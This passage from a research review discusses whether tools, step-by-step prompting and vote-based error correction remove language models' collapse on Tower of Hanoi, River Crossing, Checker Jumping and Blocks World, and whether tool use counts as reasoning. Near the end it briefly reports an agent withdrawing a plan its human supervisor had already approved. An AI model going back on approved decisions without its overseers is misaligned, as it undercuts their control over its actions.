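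Shojaee and colleagues largely agree that solution length does not predict failure across puzzles, but they doubt that the need to search explains the early failures on River Crossing, because its puzzles are so small. Three pairs and a boat have at most 128 arrangements, while eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi have 6,561. The complaint about length therefore does little to weaken Apple's comparisons between sizes of the same puzzle, but it does more to weaken any claim that one limit explains the failures on all four puzzles.

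Khan and colleagues make a similar complaint, and attribute the early failures on River Crossing to the puzzle's difficulty. They say it is PSPACE-complete, a label for problems with no known efficient method. They cite no proof, and the label does not fit a puzzle with so few arrangements to search and a short rule about N and k that determines whether a solution exists. Opus and Lawsen made a related mistake when they called River Crossing NP-hard, a similar label, and the second version of their comment leaves the puzzle out of its table of difficulty.

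A model working in text can easily make mistakes on a puzzle that is simple for a program. Utsho and colleagues point out that many boatloads look possible but break the safety rule, and that a single unsafe arrangement makes the whole answer wrong. With three pairs and a two-seat boat, a solver can load the first trip in 21 ways, but only nine are safe.

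## Does giving a model tools remove the collapse, and does that count as reasoning?

To help models solve Apple's puzzles, researchers have let them run code, let them make one or a few moves at a time, or used software to split a puzzle into thousands of separate calls to a model. Only a code tool frees the model from working out the moves, so the results differ.

### Running code

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran the repeated comparison that Khan and colleagues had not. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and two standard counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. The two Qwen entries are the same model with thinking turned on or off. Each model made five attempts at each of Apple's four puzzles at sizes 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, under four conditions:

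- **Text only:** the model answered Apple's prompt directly.
- **Python:** the model wrote a program and an interpreter ran it.
- **Pseudocode:** the model wrote a program and then traced through it itself, with no interpreter.
- **Scratchpad:** the model could spread its answer over up to five responses, passing notes from each to the next.

The table gives the number of successes out of five. The scores with Python were the same at every size.

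| Puzzle | R1, text only | R1, Python | V3, Python | Qwen 3 Thinking, Python | Qwen 3, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 up to seven disks, then 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World | 5 with three blocks, 4 with five, then 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| River Crossing | 1 with three pairs, then 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Python removed the collapse on Tower of Hanoi. All four models solved the 13-disk puzzle, which takes 8,191 moves, on every attempt. With pseudocode, they all still failed at nine disks, so the improvement came from running the program, not writing it. This is what Khan and colleagues' argument predicts.

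On Blocks World, the reasoning models succeeded with Python in all ten attempts, while the standard models succeeded in three out of ten. Python made the standard models worse at the smallest puzzles. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 solved the three-block puzzle four times out of five and Qwen 3 solved it every time. A model that writes a faulty program can fail at a puzzle it could have solved without Python.

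The totals overstate the number of independent trials. If the attempts were independent, a model with an 80% chance of success on each would score exactly four out of five at all six sizes only about once in 200 times. More likely, each model wrote about five programs per puzzle, each of which either worked at every size or failed at every size.

The River Crossing scores have a more serious problem. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but with seven or more pairs that means a three-seat boat, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. Yet they report that DeepSeek-R1 solved these puzzles four times out of five, and they do not explain how. Either the boats were larger than the paper states or the checker accepted invalid answers. The scores for seven or more pairs therefore can't be used as evidence, and a faulty checker would also cast doubt on R1's success with three and five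 pairs.

The Checker Jumping results are puzzling for the opposite reason. No model solved the puzzle in any of 480 attempts, even with three checkers of each colour, which takes 15 moves. That version has only 140 possible arrangements, by a formula from Utsho and colleagues, so a correct search program would finish almost instantly. The models may have turned the rules into code incorrectly, or there may have been a fault in the prompt or the program that checked their answers. Song and colleagues conclude that models still can't solve some hard reasoning tasks even with tools, but other researchers have since had models solve much larger versions of Checker Jumping without code.

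Song and colleagues also claim that reasoning models with tools "consistently outperform" standard ones. Their data support this for Blocks World with Python, but the two kinds of model did equally well on Tower of Hanoi with Python. On Blocks World with a scratchpad, Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 3 Thinking.

### A few moves at a time

The scratchpad helped DeepSeek-R1 solve Blocks World puzzles with up to 11 blocks. But on Tower of Hanoi, R1 still failed at nine disks, and its score at seven disks fell from five out of five to three out of five.

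Dellibarda Varela and colleagues shortened the responses further by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves per prompt and starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. The number of tokens it used per request rose with puzzle size and then dropped, much as Apple had found.

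No response in this experiment was long, so the length of the answer can't be the only reason models reduce their effort. But asking for a few moves at a time does not reduce the total number of moves. A model that averages one error per 150 moves would still fail about four out of five eight-disk puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the failures to the structure of the larger puzzles, but accumulated errors would produce similar results.

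They also had two copies of the model take turns, each working out the current position from the other's latest moves. This setup did worse. Problems began at four disks, a puzzle that takes only 15 moves. The models rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found similar loops in models given a tool for moving disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time on puzzles of up to eight disks. Software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks. They could also see all their earlier moves, and had at most three legal moves to choose from at each step. Their success rate still collapsed at a smaller puzzle size than when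 they wrote out the whole solution at once.

With eight disks, the models repeated a sequence of moves they had already tried from the same position about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues also used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one. This measure is 0 when two patterns of choice are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices diverged further from those of both players. The models favored certain moves over others, but these were increasingly the wrong ones.

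Su and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily recite a list of moves it memorised in training when it writes the whole solution at once than when it makes one move at a time. If so, some of the success in Apple's text-only test also came from memory.

The experiment has large gaps. Su and colleagues did not repeat their trials, tested only one puzzle, and gave the move tool only to models with thinking turned off. The thinking versions did better at writing out whole solutions, and might have done better with the tool too. The move tool also does much less than the tools Khan and colleagues had in mind, because it can't carry out a plan or search for one.

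### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed all 1,048,575 moves of 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a code tool. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and made a separate set of calls for every move. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

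Software collected answers for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong in preliminary tests.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. The chance that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is:

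```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

To solve the whole puzzle, the vote has to come out right 1,048,575 times in a row. Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 for short answers. At that rate, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Lead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no error correction) | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
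| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes errors are independent. If the model made the same mistake every time it saw a position, more votes would not help. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 positions and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, but the final solution had no errors.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, which works for any even number of disks, so that they could test execution separately from the ability to find a method. They note that models usually suggest the same strategy when asked, so the prompt probably gave the model little that it could not have produced itself. But the researchers also decided how to divide the task, and software stored the position and counted the votes.

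Having an algorithm in the prompt did not help the models Apple tested. The difference suggests that models could make individual moves but not hundreds in a row without error correction. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, so larger puzzles did not make each move harder when every call started afresh. The models Su tested also made one move at a time, but they worked with a growing history and had no voting to correct a bad choice.

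### Errors that voting can't fix

*LEAD*, by researchers at EPFL and Apple, shows where this method fails. It tests separate calls on Checker Jumping as well as Tower of Hanoi, again with the strategy in the prompt and no tools. On Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Once p is below one half, collecting more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

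The proposed remedy is to have the model look ahead when its answers disagree. It predicts the next eight moves, both from the current position and from the one before, and the software takes a vote across the overlapping predictions. A hard step can become easier when the model starts from an earlier position. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

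With voting alone, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour and 16% of those with 12. With lookahead, it solved 100% of the 11-checker puzzles, 56% of the 12-checker puzzles, and 76% of puzzles with 13, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, but used about 43 million tokens per solution. A short program following the same strategy would produce those moves almost instantly.

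Splitting up the work can therefore let models solve much larger puzzles before their accuracy collapses, even without a code tool. But people provided the method in both studies, so the results show that models can execute long procedures with enough checking, not that they can devise them.

### Newer models

Utsho and colleagues tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy still fell sharply beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. They argue that a model following a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop suggests that it relies on superficial patterns. But accumulated errors can also produce a sudden drop, so the drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

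*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocks World planning. It uses more thinking tokens in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas the models Apple tested used fewer as they approached collapse. In its thinking text, it also works out which blocks must come off before each target block can move, which looks more like following a procedure than recalling an answer. Neither study was designed to measure how much a code tool adds.

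### Is using a tool reasoning?

Shojaee and colleagues reply to their critics that tools make models more useful and raise their scores, but do not improve their reasoning. They give the example of a student who objects to integrating by hand in an exam because software can do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. A model could likewise reproduce a program from its training data without working anything out.

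Shojaee and colleagues also invoke the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room to argue that a model could use a tool effectively without understanding the problem. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers that look like a fluent speaker's. Searle argued that the person still doesn't understand Chinese.

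The example also counts against Apple's test. The person in the room follows a written procedure step by step, as Apple asked the models to do when it put the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt. If doing so does not prove understanding, then writing out all 1,023 moves for ten disks would not prove it either.

Tower of Hanoi provides weak evidence for either side. All four of Song's models wrote a working program every time, including the two that answered without thinking first, so success with Python mostly shows that a model has memorized a textbook exercise. Khan and colleagues are also right that the text-only version turns the model into a "human simulator". Once a model has the rule, the 900th move requires accuracy but no new idea. The text-only version usefully measures how reliably a model follows a long procedure, but that is only one part of reasoning.

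Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools. In Song's tests, DeepSeek-R1 failed every text-only attempt at nine disks and at seven blocks, but it wrote programs that solved both. The weakness did not carry over to these programs because short programs need far fewer correct steps than long lists of moves, though it might still matter in a large software project.

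Repairing a wrong plan is a better test of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools are valuable when no known program solves the problem and the model has to develop one. In Khan and colleagues' twenty-pair puzzle, o4-mini changed its plan. The Python simulation could reveal that the old plan failed, but the model had to come up with the new one. GPT-4o had the same tool and still presented a wrong answer. Su's models kept looping even though they received feedback after every move, so feedback alone does not make a model change its plan.

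This looks much more like reasoning than printing a Hanoi solution does, and a test without tools would have missed it. But River Crossing is a well-known puzzle, and o4-mini may have remembered another method. Guasch and Valdez describe an agent that withdrew a plan its human supervisor had already approved because it had found a better one. That is also a single case, and they attribute it partly to their supervision procedure. Researchers could get stronger evidence by giving models unfamiliar puzzles with no published solution and counting how often they notice that a plan is wrong and fix it.

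Lawrence Chan asks why anyone should judge a language model apart from the system it runs in, when products such as ChatGPT already include a code interpreter. On this view, recognising that a task calls for a program is part of intelligence.

Chan is right if the question is what an AI product can do. But a system's success does not show how much the model contributed. In the million-move solution, people provided the strategy and software handled the voting. One way to isolate the model's contribution is to keep the tool and change the model, or turn its thinking off. When Song and colleagues did this on Blocks World, the reasoning models succeeded ten times out of ten and the standard models three times. On Tower of Hanoi the change made no difference, presumably because all the models already knew the program.
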